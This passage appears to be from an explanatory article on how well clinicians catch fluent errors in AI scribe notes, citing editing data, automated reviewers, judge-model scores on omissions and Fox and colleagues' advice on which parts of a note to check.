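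Nobody has properly measured how many fluent errors clinicians catch before signing. The editing data from the California pilot are only indirect evidence. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in their drafts, with averages for individual physicians ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. A physician may have left a note unedited after reading it carefully and finding it correct, or edited one heavily only for style. But the wide range in editing makes it unlikely that everyone checked to the same standard.

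In a vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was always right and caught everything the clinicians did, the clinicians overlooked about three-quarters of the faulty notes. False alarms would make that share smaller. But the clinicians had been asked to look for errors, and a doctor signing notes between appointments may check less carefully.

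Fluent errors are hard to catch because nothing about them looks wrong. A precise calendar date reads as well as "started yesterday" and may suggest extra care. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed more errors when the text sounded confident. Preference training could make review harder if it removes the clumsy errors that a detector finds and leaves the plausible ones.

Clinicians may also check less as a tool improves, a risk that delegates raised at a workshop run by the British regulator. Better drafts may therefore not lead to more accurate patient records. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a scribe makes a serious error in 5% of notes and reviewers catch 80% of these errors, which leaves errors in 1% of signed notes. If training cuts the scribe's rate to 2% but reviewers then catch only half, the rate in signed notes is still 1%.

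Flagging possible errors might help. The two doctors who checked Fox and colleagues' results agreed with 45 of the 46 errors they were shown. That could mean nearly all the errors were genuine, or that the doctors deferred to whoever had flagged them. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judging whether flagged errors were genuine agreed with each other only a little more than chance would predict (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

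Automated flags are also weakest for omissions. In a companion study by Fox's team, language models used as judges could usually tell a note with added or altered content from a clean one, scoring between 0.79 and 0.94 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. For notes with missing content, they scored between 0.50 and 0.63. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking each one against the note caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones.

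For now, Fox and colleagues advise clinicians to concentrate on the parts of a note where their audit found the most serious errors: allergies and medication, examination findings, the patient's identity, the diagnosis given aloud, and plans recorded as already carried out. They also propose an experiment that has not yet been done, in which clinicians would review the audited notes at a realistic speed and researchers would count how many of the confirmed errors the clinicians catch.
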